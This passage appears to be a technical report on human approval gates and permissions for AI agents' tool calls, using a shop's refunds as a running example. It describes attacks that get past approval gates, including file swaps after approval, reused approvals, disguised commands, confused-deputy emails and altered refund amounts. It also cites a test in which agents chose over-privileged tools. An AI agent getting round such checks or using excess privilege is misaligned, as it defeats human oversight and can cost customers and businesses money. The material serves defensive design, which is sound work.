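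On the 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set exactly in 69.0% of cases. The main action matched in 90.0%, regardless of secondary labels. Agreement was 77.8% on data sensitivity and 86.9% on outside effects. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so results would probably be better on an ordinary collection. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, matching keywords such as "delete" or "send" gave an exact match in 43.3% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the model.

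The figures measure agreement with people who read the same descriptions. If a description leaves out that a tool deletes something, the people and the model can give the tool the same wrong label. The labels also apply to the tool in general and don't account for the arguments in a particular call.

The direction of an error matters more than these averages suggest. If the model labels a harmless tool as dangerous, the user sees an unnecessary prompt or the agent can't do something useful, and someone will probably complain. If it labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the call runs and nobody has a reason to look at it. Yan simulated rules that blocked one type of action completely. With the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

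For this reason, Yan's software prompts the user whenever the model reports low confidence, its output is invalid or no rule applies. In the simulation, sending the low-confidence cases to the user cut the share of missed tools from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, even though 5 of 10 difficult tools received different action labels when Yan ran the model repeatedly. Running the model several times and prompting the user whenever the labels differ might catch more missed tools, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

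Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The shop doesn't need a classifier, since a developer can read the code of five tools in an afternoon. For a company that connects hundreds of tools, the classifier's labels could be a first draft, with a person checking every tool it marks as harmless.

### When is asking worth the cost?

The criteria identify what matters about a call but don't settle where to draw the line. A simple calculation can help. For a given call, let

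- p be the chance that the call is wrong,
- d the chance that the approver notices if it is,
- L the loss if a wrong call goes through,
- r the share of that loss the shop can recover afterwards, and
- c the cost of asking, including the approver's time and the delay.

If the gate lets the call run, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − r). If it asks, the approver stops a fraction d of the wrong calls, which leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L × (1 − r), and the shop pays c. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

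p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

The table applies this to the shop, using numbers invented for illustration. In this example, the approver notices 70% of wrong calls (d = 0.7) and each prompt costs $0.50.

| Call | p | L | r | Loss prevented by asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one order | 2% | $1 | 0 | $0.01 | Run |
| Draft a reply | 10% | $5 | 0.95 | $0.02 | Run |
| Send an email | 5% | $40 | 0.1 | $1.26 | Ask |
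| Refund $20 | 3% | $20 | 0.3 | $0.29 | Run |
| Refund $140 | 3% | $140 | 0.3 | $2.06 | Ask |
| Refund $5,000 | 3% | $5,000 | 0.3 | $73.50 | Ask |
| Delete a customer record | 2% | $500 | 0 | $7.00 | Ask |

The draft is the call most likely to be wrong, but it runs without approval because the support worker can rewrite it. On these numbers, refunds need approval only above about $34, so the shop's current rule, which has the support worker approve every refund up to $200, wastes some effort. If the shop lets small refunds run without approval, it also needs a limit on their total. If the loss from a look-up grows by $1 with each record, a request for 36 or more orders should wait for approval.

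Making the deletion reversible is another way to avoid a prompt. If the shop keeps deleted records for 30 days and can restore them, r might rise to 0.95. The loss prevented by asking would then fall to $0.35, and the deletion could run without a prompt. Making an action reversible can be better than asking about it, because it also helps when the approver would have missed the mistake.

Fewer actions need approval when the cost of asking is higher. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a formal model of a related problem, in which an agent that lacks information can search for it or ask a person. In one example, the agent asks immediately if a question costs 1.5 units or less, but at 60 units it asks only after six failed searches.

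### Limits of the calculation

The shop doesn't know p. It could estimate p from past mistakes, but a new model or a new kind of attack would make the estimate out of date. The decision to ask doesn't always depend much on the exact value, though. Asking about a $5,000 refund is worthwhile if more than about 1 such call in 4,900 is wrong, so almost any plausible estimate would justify asking. For the $140 refund, the break-even point is about 1 in 137, so a careful shop and a relaxed one could decide differently.

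The chance that the approver notices, d, isn't fixed either. Huang and Zhou warn that people who see too many prompts begin to approve them reflexively. Each new prompt can therefore make the existing ones less effective, and the calculation misses this if the shop considers one call at a time. In unclear cases, defaulting to "ask" is still better than letting an unknown tool run, but the shop should then classify the tool so that the prompts don't continue forever.

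If d, the share of mistakes the approver notices, falls from 0.7 to 0.1, asking about the $140 refund prevents an expected loss of only $0.29. Under the formula, the refund should then run without approval, although it's just as likely to be wrong as before. A d this low suggests that this kind of prompt no longer works, so the shop could send fewer prompts, lower the refund limit or remove the tool. The $5,000 refund still needs approval under the formula, but an approver who notices only 10% of mistakes leaves an expected loss of $94.50 on each request.

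L is also open to dispute. If an email reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may suffer more than the shop. A shop that counts only its own losses will set L too low and ask for approval too rarely. Expected loss is also a poor guide to disasters because it is an average. A business that can't survive losing its customer database shouldn't let an agent delete it just because a low probability makes the expected loss look acceptable.

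### Whom to ask

The calculation determines whether an action needs approval, but not who should approve it. Both the $140 refund and the $5,000 refund need approval. The first goes to the support worker and the second to the finance manager because the shop has authorised the support worker to approve refunds only up to $200. If the shop raised that limit to $6,000, the support worker could approve both, though the risk would be the same.

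A larger expected loss doesn't automatically require a more senior approver, either. Deleting a customer record has an expected loss of $7.00, far below that of the $5,000 refund, but it may still need admin approval if the support worker has no authority over customer data. The person with that authority might be a data protection officer rather than the finance manager, who may not know which records the shop has to keep.

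The gate should therefore check permissions before it considers the cost of asking. Suppose the look-up tool could also open the shop's payroll records, which the support worker isn't allowed to see. The gate should refuse that look-up even if its expected loss is only a few cents and the formula would let it run.

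## How does the runtime hold an action until it is approved?

The shop's runtime has to hold each call that needs approval until it is approved. Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots and the agent proposes a $150 refund. The support worker can approve refunds of up to $200, so this one needs user approval. That approval may come in ten seconds or after the weekend. In either case, the runtime must send the same refund the support worker saw, and send it only once.

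### From proposal to refund

The refund goes through eight steps:

1. The runtime intercepts the call before anything reaches the payment system.
2. The runtime evaluates the shop's policy. It looks up what the arguments refer to, such as the order and the card that paid for the boots, and then decides to allow, hold or deny the refund. Here it holds the refund.
3. The runtime suspends the run and saves it. The record contains the exact refund, the conversation so far and the point where the agent stopped, so the program can shut down and restart without losing the request.
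4. The runtime shows the support worker the refund's actual arguments.
5. The runtime records the decision, who made it and when.
6. Immediately before sending, the runtime checks that the approval is still valid and that the refund hasn't changed.
7. The runtime marks the approval as used and sends the refund to the payment system.
8. The runtime returns the result to the model, which can then write to the customer.

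The pseudocode below uses a fingerprint, a short code computed from the refund's exact content. Changing even one digit of the amount changes the fingerprint.

```
when the model proposes a call:
    action   = resolve(call)           # exact order, amount and card
    decision = policy(action, state)
    if decision is DENY:  tell the model and stop
    if decision is ALLOW: send(action), return the result and stop
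    save(id, action, fingerprint(action), PENDING, expiry time)
    show(action) to the approver and suspend the run

when someone answers request id:
    check that this person may decide this action
    change PENDING to APPROVED or REJECTED
    resume the run

when the run resumes with status APPROVED:
    in one indivisible step:
        check that the approval has not expired
        check that fingerprint(action) equals the saved one
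        check that policy(action, state) is not DENY
        change APPROVED to USED
    result = send(action)
    save the result and return it to the model
```

The step has to be indivisible because two copies of the runtime might resume the same run. Only one of them can change the status to "used", so only one can send the refund.

The approver's screen should show the amount and card from the saved refund call. If it showed the model's summary instead, the support worker could read "$150 for returned boots" and approve a call for $1,500. But the arguments alone may not be enough to judge a request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends also showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the main points highlighted.

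The agent can keep working while the refund waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system in which 20 of the 85 tools need approval. The agent receives a message that its request is pending and can move on to other tasks. When the approver agrees, the system reloads the saved arguments and continues from where it stopped, so the model cannot rewrite the call with different values.

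Cloudflare offers an approval gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Developers may change the tools or the prompt during that time, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript recommends storing a version number with each saved run. The saved data also includes the application's own context, along with any password a developer has put there.

### How the policy reaches a decision

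*Agentao* writes the policy decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the runtime and P the policy. PROMPT means the call waits for a person. In the boots example, the tool is the refund tool, the arguments include $150 and the order number, and the policy contains the shop's $200 limit. The state includes the agent's mode, and in a read-only mode the function denies the refund whatever the amount.

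*Agentao* checks for denials before anything else. It rejects operations that are always unsafe, then calls that would change something in read-only mode, then anything forbidden for the current run. Suppose the shop allows refunds under $20 but denies refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud. A $15 refund to such an account matches both rules. If the software stopped at the first match and the permissive rule came first, it would issue the refund despite the denial.

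After those denials, however, *Agentao* goes through the host application's own rules and applies the first one that matches. The order of the list can therefore change the outcome. If "allow refunds on orders from the last 30 days" stands above "ask about refunds over $20", the $150 refund goes out without a prompt. A safer method is to collect every matching rule and apply the strictest, with ALLOW < PROMPT < DENY:

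decision = max { outcome of rule r : r matches the call }

The order of the rules then has no effect, and adding a rule can't loosen restrictions that already apply to a call. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, includes a similar principle. If an action has an effect that calls for stricter treatment than the action's own setting, the stricter treatment applies. However, exceptions become harder to write. A shop that denies refunds on sale items has to exclude faulty items from that rule, because adding a second rule that allows their refunds wouldn't override the denial.

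The two designs also differ on calls that match no rule. Saha's draft denies an action type that has no policy, while *Agentao*'s published procedure lets the call run unless the tool itself requires confirmation.

A policy is also only as reliable as the values it checks. In one *Agentao* example, the runtime sends a reply to a customer if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9. But the model supplies that value and can write 0.95 for a bad reply. A refund amount is safer to check, because the payment system will pay whatever amount the call contains.

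In Saha's draft, the software that decides whether to permit each action enforces a limit on total refunds by reserving money from a budget when it permits a refund. This prevents two $150 refunds requested at the same moment from both passing under a $200 limit, which could happen if each check counted only the money already paid.

### One exact action, once

Suppose the support worker approves the $150 refund, and the amount in the call then changes to $1,500, perhaps because of a bug or a malicious email that led the agent to edit the request. At step 6 the runtime computes a new fingerprint, finds that it doesn't match the saved one, and refuses to send the money. To issue a $1,500 refund, the agent has to submit a new request, which goes to the finance manager.

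*HGC* (Majid, 2026) is a design for keeping an organisation's controls in place when it changes agent providers. It separates approval, which permits an action, from dispatch, when the software sends it. Between the two, a colleague might refund the same boots by hand, or the support worker might lose the authority to approve refunds. Majid therefore requires a fresh check of authority and approval just before dispatch. Majid specifies the design and argues that it is safe, but hasn't yet built or measured it.

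The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result. If the call is only "refund the customer's default card", someone could change the default card after the approval, and the refund would go to a different card even though the text of the call was the same. The runtime avoids this by looking up the card before asking for approval and including it in the fingerprint.

Jing found the same weakness in an early version of the gate, which fingerprinted what the agent said it would do but not the file that would run. In tests, the agent's side obtained an approval, swapped the file and continued. Two of the seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. Jing then had both the gate and the program that executes actions fingerprint the file's contents, and after that none of the seven variants ran.

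An approval should also expire, because the second policy check catches only changes that the software can look up, such as an order that someone has already refunded. It would miss a customer's phone call to say they have decided to keep the boots. An expiry time limits how outdated the support worker's information can be when the refund goes out. A refund approval might last a day, and an approval to change a live database only a few minutes.

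Finally, an approval must work only once. Otherwise, an agent that retries after a slow response could pay the customer twice, and an attacker could reuse a genuine approval repeatedly. An earlier version of Jing's gate blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the gate blocked all of them once approvals became single-use. Saha's draft combines these conditions by requiring a granted, unexpired and unused approval for an equivalent action.

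An outside bank or auditor may want proof of consent without trusting the shop's database. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft standard, proposes that the approver cryptographically sign the exact action, so outsiders can check the approval themselves.

### Rejection, silence and crashes

When the support worker rejects the refund, the runtime sends nothing to the payment system and returns a rejection message to the model. In Pan and Hou's system, the message includes the approver's reason, which the agent can pass on. *Agentao* adds an instruction not to attempt the same thing another way, though the model may not follow it.

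If nobody answers, the refund should stay unpaid. Jing's gate denies an unanswered request after a fixed time and doesn't attribute the denial to anyone, so the log doesn't show that the support worker rejected something they never saw. AWS suggests alerting a second reviewer or a manager, with blocking as the usual fallback. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends failing closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

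The runtime may close a request as expired while the support worker is pressing "approve". Agno handles such races by letting the application specify the status it expects the request to have, so the update to "approved" succeeds only if the request is still pending.

Crashes are harder to handle, because what the runtime should do depends on when it stopped:

- If it crashed before marking the approval as used, it hasn't sent the refund. After a restart, it can repeat the checks and continue.
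- If it crashed after marking the approval but before sending, the customer has received nothing.
- If it crashed after sending but before receiving a reply, the customer may already have the money.

After a restart, the last two cases look identical because the runtime finds a used approval and no result in both. Majid's design records the outcome as unknown and never sends that request again. A person or another program then looks up the refund in the payment system. The pseudocode marks the approval as used before sending the refund, which risks a missing refund to avoid a double one. If the runtime sent the refund first, a crash before it marked the approval as used would leave a valid approval for money that had already gone out.

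The agent could still propose the same refund again as a new request. So while an action's outcome is unknown, Majid blocks other actions that might duplicate or depend on it. By default, the block covers every action the host controls in the same run. Majid acknowledges that this can delay unrelated work. The shop could narrow the block to refunds on the same order if its software can reliably identify them.

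Sending a request once doesn't guarantee that it takes effect once, because the payment provider could process it twice. Many systems handle this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request. Pan and Hou's system computes the key from selected arguments and returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours by default. But if the shop's key contained only the order number and the amount, a customer who returned two $150 pairs of boots from one order would get only one refund. Using the approval's ID as the key would avoid this.

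A lost result can also make the running total wrong. Under Saha's draft, the software that carries out an action must report what happened. If a deadline passes without a report, the permission becomes void and the reserved money returns to the budget. But if the refund went out and only the report was lost, the shop counts as available $150 that it has already spent. It would be safer to check with the payment provider before returning the money to the budget.

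### A test of an enforced gate

Jing, who found high failure rates when approval rules were in the prompt, also tested the gate itself by running 313 benchmark cases against eight versions of the system, from one with no gate to the full version. The cases were 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 disguised dangerous ones, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals, and 32 deliberately broken set-ups, such as a missing policy file.

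The main measure was the share of disguised attacks that got through. Jing left out five that could never have run, which left 117. These are the five most comparable versions:

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% |
| Full gate with approvals and records | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check of the file's contents before it runs | 30.8% |
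| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox limits a program to certain files and operations, regardless of how the request is worded. It enforces those limits when the program tries to access a file, whereas the gate evaluates the request and can misclassify a disguised one. The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%.

Checking the file's contents raised the share of approval attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, leaving 3 of the 31 unblocked. It did not change the share of disguised commands blocked.

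The 7.7% came from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) had an effect. The agreement is partly luck, because none of those five were attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. Three of them deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one deleted a decoy file outside it, which the sandbox should have prevented. Jing also ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, which gives better evidence that it works. Turning it off let 45 more attacks run, and no attack ran only when it was on.

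Jing again counted "ask a person" as permission, so the rates are too high for an organization where a person answers and refuses bad requests. By a separate measure, the full version wrongly permitted 23.0% of dangerous operations, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases. The system failed closed in only 87.5% of the broken set-ups.

The full version also blocked some legitimate work, refusing 6 of the 54 ordinary operations, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The simulation had refused 11, but Jing found that five of those only read data and that the real sandbox would have allowed them. The gate permitted the other six, but the sandbox stopped them, mostly because the two components had different lists of places where the agent could write. Giving both the same list should remove many of these refusals.

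Running the tests exposed four defects that no design review had caught. Two were the swapped file and the reusable approval. The third was in the log, which lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower. The fourth was a programming mistake that caused an error on certain requests. The gate denied those requests, so the totals made it look stricter when part of it was broken.

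The shop's refunds are easier to check than the commands Jing tested on a Windows computer, because a refund has an order, an amount and a card, while the same deletion can take many forms. But a sandbox gives the shop little protection against a $1,500 refund made through the proper refund tool. Jing designed both the gate and the attacks, so attacks from someone else might succeed more often.

### The gate in two frameworks

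In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer attaches the approval rule to the tool. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python lets the rule be either "always" or a function that reads the arguments. If the shop let refunds of up to $20 run freely, its code might look like this:

```python
async def needs_person(_ctx, params, _call_id):
    return Decimal(params["amount"]) > 20

@function_tool(needs_approval=needs_person)
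async def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: str) -> str:
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The $150 refund makes the function return true, and the run stops with a list of pending calls. The application saves the run, asks someone for approval, marks each call as approved or rejected, and resumes the run. The function returns only true or false, so the application has to decide whether to ask the support worker or the finance manager.

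Agno's approval setting, in its documented form, applies to a tool as a whole. The shop could create a separate tool for refunds above $200:

```python
@approval(type="required")
@tool(requires_confirmation=True)
def issue_large_refund(order_id: str, amount: str) -> str:
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The code for the smaller-refund tool would then have to reject any amount above $200, or the agent could use that tool to issue larger refunds without the finance manager's approval.

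In Agno's *Resolve a persistent AgentOS approval record*, the application releases a held call by looking up the stored record, resolving it and then continuing the run without sending the decision again. If the record is missing or still pending, continuing the run fails with an error. OpenAI's SDK gives the application the saved run, but the application must build the list of requests, the approver's screen and the record of who decided. Agno therefore provides more of what an admin approval needs, while OpenAI's rule can take the amount into account without a second tool.

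Both have a shortcut that could bypass the shop's rule. OpenAI's SDK lets an approver approve every call to a tool for the rest of the run. If the support worker did this for the $150 refund, a later call for $1,500 in the same run would go ahead without a prompt. An ordinary approval covers only one call, which the SDK identifies by its ID. The guides don't describe a fingerprint of the arguments, so the shop should keep saved runs where the agent can't edit them.

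In Agno, trusted code that continues a run can supply the decision itself instead of relying on the stored record. The shop must therefore restrict who can continue runs as well as who can approve them. When an operator turns on authorization in Agno's server, resolving a request requires a specific permission, which also lets its holder continue a run that is still waiting for approval.

### Where the gate can sit

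Both examples put the gate in the agent framework, the software that runs the agent's loop. The gate can also sit closer to the payment system, where it has access to less of the conversation but more of what the agent does.

| Position | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The tool, its arguments, the conversation and what the agent has already read | What a script does once it starts, and any route around the framework |
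| Gateway between agents and tools | The caller, the tool and its arguments, across many agents | The conversation, unless the framework passes it on, and traffic that takes another route |
| Service that holds the credentials | The final amount and recipient | Why the agent wants to make the payment |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | What a request means to the business |

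A check benefits most clearly from access to the conversation when the same call can be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent did earlier. Microsoft, which publishes a specification for checks at eight points in an agent's run, gives the example of an agent with access to Slack, the workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless until the agent has read a confidential document, which the post could then leak. Checking the credential alone can't catch this, because the credential is valid in both cases.

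A framework's checks may not all cover the same calls. In OpenAI's SDK, the checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, and the checks on the final answer run only for the last. An agent between them could issue the refund without triggering either check. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

A gateway gives a company with many agents one place to write its rules. Uppala's tool-hiding proxy is a simple version. But a gateway may cover less than it appears to. Majid notes that the policy check in Amazon's AgentCore gateway covers tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, but not requests for prompts or resources. The check also has a mode that logs its decisions without blocking anything, which an operator could mistake for protection.

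A gate in the service that holds the payment password is the hardest to bypass, since the agent can't pay anyone without that password. Majid requires the host to withhold every credential and network route that would let the agent get around the check. Putting the gate in the payment service also means the shop has to trust less of its other software. Saha's draft doesn't protect against a compromised program that asks permission for one action and carries out another. If the payment service compares each refund with the approval record, a compromised agent framework can't turn an approved $150 refund into a $1,500 one.

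The operating system can stop a disguised command that the other positions misread, as in Jing's test. But it can't block a refund based on its amount, because a $150 refund and a $1,500 refund both leave the computer as an encrypted connection to the same payment provider.

The shop can enforce approval in more than one place. The agent framework can pause the run and show the support worker the request, because it has access to the conversation. The payment service can check the approval and the amount before it pays. A sandbox can keep the agent away from the file that contains the payment password. Without the sandbox, the other two checks would be easy to bypass.

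## How do roles and permissions limit an agent?

Permissions determine which tool calls an agent may attempt, and approval determines which of those go ahead. Narrower permissions therefore leave fewer calls that depend on an approver's attention.

### Role-based access control

In role-based access control (RBAC), as Sandhu (1998) defines it, permissions belong to roles, and users acquire them by becoming members of those roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out a common version, and a model from NIST, the US standards institute, became an American national standard in 2004. The core of RBAC is three sets and two relations:

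- U, the users
- R, the roles
- P, the permissions, each of which is an operation on an object, such as "read" on order records
- UA ⊆ U × R, which records who holds which role
- PA ⊆ P × R, which records which permissions each role carries

A user's permissions are then

perm(u) = { p ∈ P : for some role r, (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA }

In RBAC, users get permissions only through roles. Suppose the shop has 30 support workers who each need the same five permissions. Linking each worker directly to each permission would take 150 entries, while a role takes 35 (30 memberships and five permissions). When someone leaves the support desk, the administrator removes one entry instead of five. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* warns that the more direct links an organisation manages, the more likely people are to keep access they should have lost.

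A "user" can also be a program, so the shop can give its agent a role of its own:

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Support worker | Read orders, draft replies, send emails, request refunds, approve refunds up to $200 |
| Finance manager | Read orders, read supplier invoices, approve refunds above $200 |
| Data protection officer | Read and delete customer records |
| Support agent | Read orders, read supplier invoices, draft replies, send emails, request refunds |

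When the agent proposes a deletion, the runtime looks up the agent's role, finds no permission to delete, and blocks the call. The table also separates requesting a refund from approving one. If the $200 limit applied to requests, a $450 refund could never reach the finance manager.

### Agents with someone else's permissions

Many companies let an agent use an employee's role instead of giving it a separate one. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes the usual arrangement as a fixed set of credentials that covers everything the employee's role might need. Consumer products have a similar problem. In an example from *AC4A* (2026), a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event has to give it access to the whole calendar, including the power to change existing events.

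Agents also sometimes use privileges they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between a tool with enough privilege for the job and one with more. Six of the 11 agents chose the tool with more privilege in over 30% of cases.

An agent with broad permissions can become a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. For example, a customer can't issue refunds, but a customer's email might persuade the agent to issue one to the wrong card. The payment system would accept the agent's valid credentials and send the money. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a real case in which hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

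Employees can exploit the same weakness if the agent runs under a shared service account, a login that belongs to a program. If that account can open payroll records, a support worker without payroll access could ask the agent for a colleague's salary and get it.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the default code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The test shows that a developer who relies on these defaults has no check on such a call. It doesn't measure how often a model would produce one, because Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance.

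### The intersection rule

A safer rule lets the agent attempt a call only if the user, the agent's own role and the current task all permit it:

effective permissions = perm(user) ∩ perm(agent) ∩ grant(task)

Suppose a support worker asks the agent to resolve a complaint about a torn coat, order 1182. Its role includes supplier invoices because the finance team uses the same agent.

| Action | Support worker | Agent's role | Task | Result |
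|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refund on order 1182 | Yes | Yes | Yes | May attempt |
| Read the supplier's invoice for the coat | No | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Approve the $140 refund | Yes | No | Yes | Denied |
| Request a refund on order 1183 | Yes | Yes | No | Denied |

Each denied action is blocked by exactly one of the three sets, so leaving out any set would let one of these actions through. The user's permissions stop the support worker from reading invoices through the agent. The agent's role stops it from approving its own refund, which would violate separation of duties. The task's grant stops a malicious email about one order from leading to a refund on another.

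An approval can widen the task's grant, for example to include order 1183 if the customer complains about that too. It can't add a permission that the support worker or the agent's role lacks. Someone has to change the role to do that.

Noyan tested a version of this rule on a synthetic company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each department had a role that capped what its agents could do. A small language model then predicted which permissions a task needed from its description, and a third layer banned dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much the layers reduced the total weight, compared with an agent that held every permission. The role caps alone reduced it by 27.9%. Adding the task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, and the bans added nothing measurable.

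The 84.4% also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Of the 100 test tasks, 21 lost at least one permission they needed and would have failed or stopped to ask the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples, withheld a needed permission on only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should withhold needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and keep precision at 0.90 or more, and no configuration did both. The direction of the result is still convincing, because a role has to cover everything the department does and so can't be limited to what one task needs.

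### Attributes

Roles work less well when permission depends on details of the call. Suppose the shop has three refund bands, four regions and two shifts, and the rules differ for each combination. It would need 24 support roles, and adding three classes of customer data would make 72. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) instead computes permission from facts about the actor, the action, the resource and the situation. One rule could cover refund requests:

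```
allow issue_refund if
    role(actor) is "support agent"
    and amount <= total of the order
    and card is the one that paid for the order
    and the shop is open
```

The order total is a limit on permission, since nobody at the shop should refund more than the customer paid. The $200 limit isn't in this rule because it only determines who has to approve a refund. Other attributes can cover an email's destination or the class of data, such as card numbers that should be hidden from the agent. Uppala's tool-hiding proxy applied the same idea to the domain of each tool.

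Checking the destination is the most direct defence against a confused deputy. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, compares the account in a call with a list of verified accounts, and it refused the call that LangChain ran. Like the rest of the policy, the list has to come from the operator, and the model must not be able to change it.

Even simple numeric checks can fail. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a refund whose amount was "not a number", a special value that is neither above nor below any limit. After Mellafe Zuvic fixed this, the gate blocked all 48 attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reasons for each refusal and tried again.

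ABAC makes some questions harder to answer, such as who may issue a refund. An auditor can list everyone whose role allows it, but under ABAC the answer also depends on the order, the card and the time of day. Many systems therefore use roles for broad limits and attributes for the details. NIST describes work on a revised standard that combines them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments, the returned data, and what a helper agent receives. A role mainly determines which tools the agent can see. Limits on returned data are easy to forget, but if an order look-up omits the customer's home address, the agent can't leak it from that result.

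### Permissions for one task

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without the password. The application receives a token that lists its permissions, called "scopes", such as reading email or editing a calendar. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they don't need.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that narrower scopes wouldn't fix the problem, because a scope permits a whole kind of operation even when the task needs only a specific one. A scope that allows refunds, for example, doesn't specify the order, amount or card, and those values may come from another service during the task. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives permission for the specific operations from the user's request. In the paper's tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious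 call.

Even a correct policy can fail to limit an agent if the token sent to the service leaves out the policy's limits. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail without specifying either. The mail service checks the token correctly and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

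A task's grant also has to allow for things the user doesn't know yet. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a project's owner and send that person a report. TraceGrant fixes the grant before the agent reads any outside data and leaves the recipient blank. A search can fill in the blank but can't add a new action or widen the grant. None of the 949 attacks in one benchmark or the 400 in another succeeded, and the agent still completed 77.32% and 83.00% of users' tasks under attack. But the guarantee holds only if the relevant data is genuine. If an attacker changes the owner's name in the project record, the report could go to the attacker.

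Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can cause harm. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a token for the current session and keeps the user's real credentials elsewhere. It checks each call against the session's permissions and attaches the real credentials only if the call passes. Permissions the user grants for the session expire when it ends.

MiniScope also works out which scopes to request. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

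minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that at least one requested scope covers each planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope s and 0 otherwise, and a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan has two calls. The narrowest scope for one allows three operations, and the narrowest for the other allows four, but a single scope with five operations covers both. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total cost of 7, while the solver picks the single scope, with a cost of 5. This matters in practice because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through several scopes.

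Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since one deletion can do more harm than ten look-ups, but developers can replace the scoring formula. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set is unique. If two sets have the same score and one exposes emails while the other exposes files, the solver may select a different set from the one the user would choose.

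MiniScope added no more than 7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. It doesn't prevent misuse within a granted scope, so a shop that grants "issue refunds" would still need to check the amount.

If an agent permitted to issue one refund passes that permission to two helpers, they can issue two refunds unless they share a count of refunds issued. Zhou and Zhang also note that revoking a credential blocks later calls but doesn't cancel a request the service has already received.

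### Writing the rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write permissions as rules about a tool's name and arguments. For the torn coat, a policy in a slightly simplified form of their notation might be:

```
forbid issue_refund  when { not amount <= 200 },
       fallback return "Needs the finance manager"
allow  look_up_order when { order_id == "1182" }
allow  issue_refund  when { order_id == "1182", amount <= 140 }
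```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. A $140 refund on order 1182 matches an "allow" rule and goes to the support worker for approval. Progent blocks a $450 refund because it matches the "forbid" rule, and a refund on order 1183 because it matches no rule. When it blocks a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message. None of these options sends the call to a finance manager, so the shop would have to add that.

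The policy doesn't yet let the agent email the customer. Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, an ordinary program for checking logical formulas, compares the calls allowed by the old and new policies. If the new policy allows nothing extra, Progent applies it automatically. Adding the email tool needs approval because it allows new calls, but Progent can later restrict the tool to the customer's address without approval.

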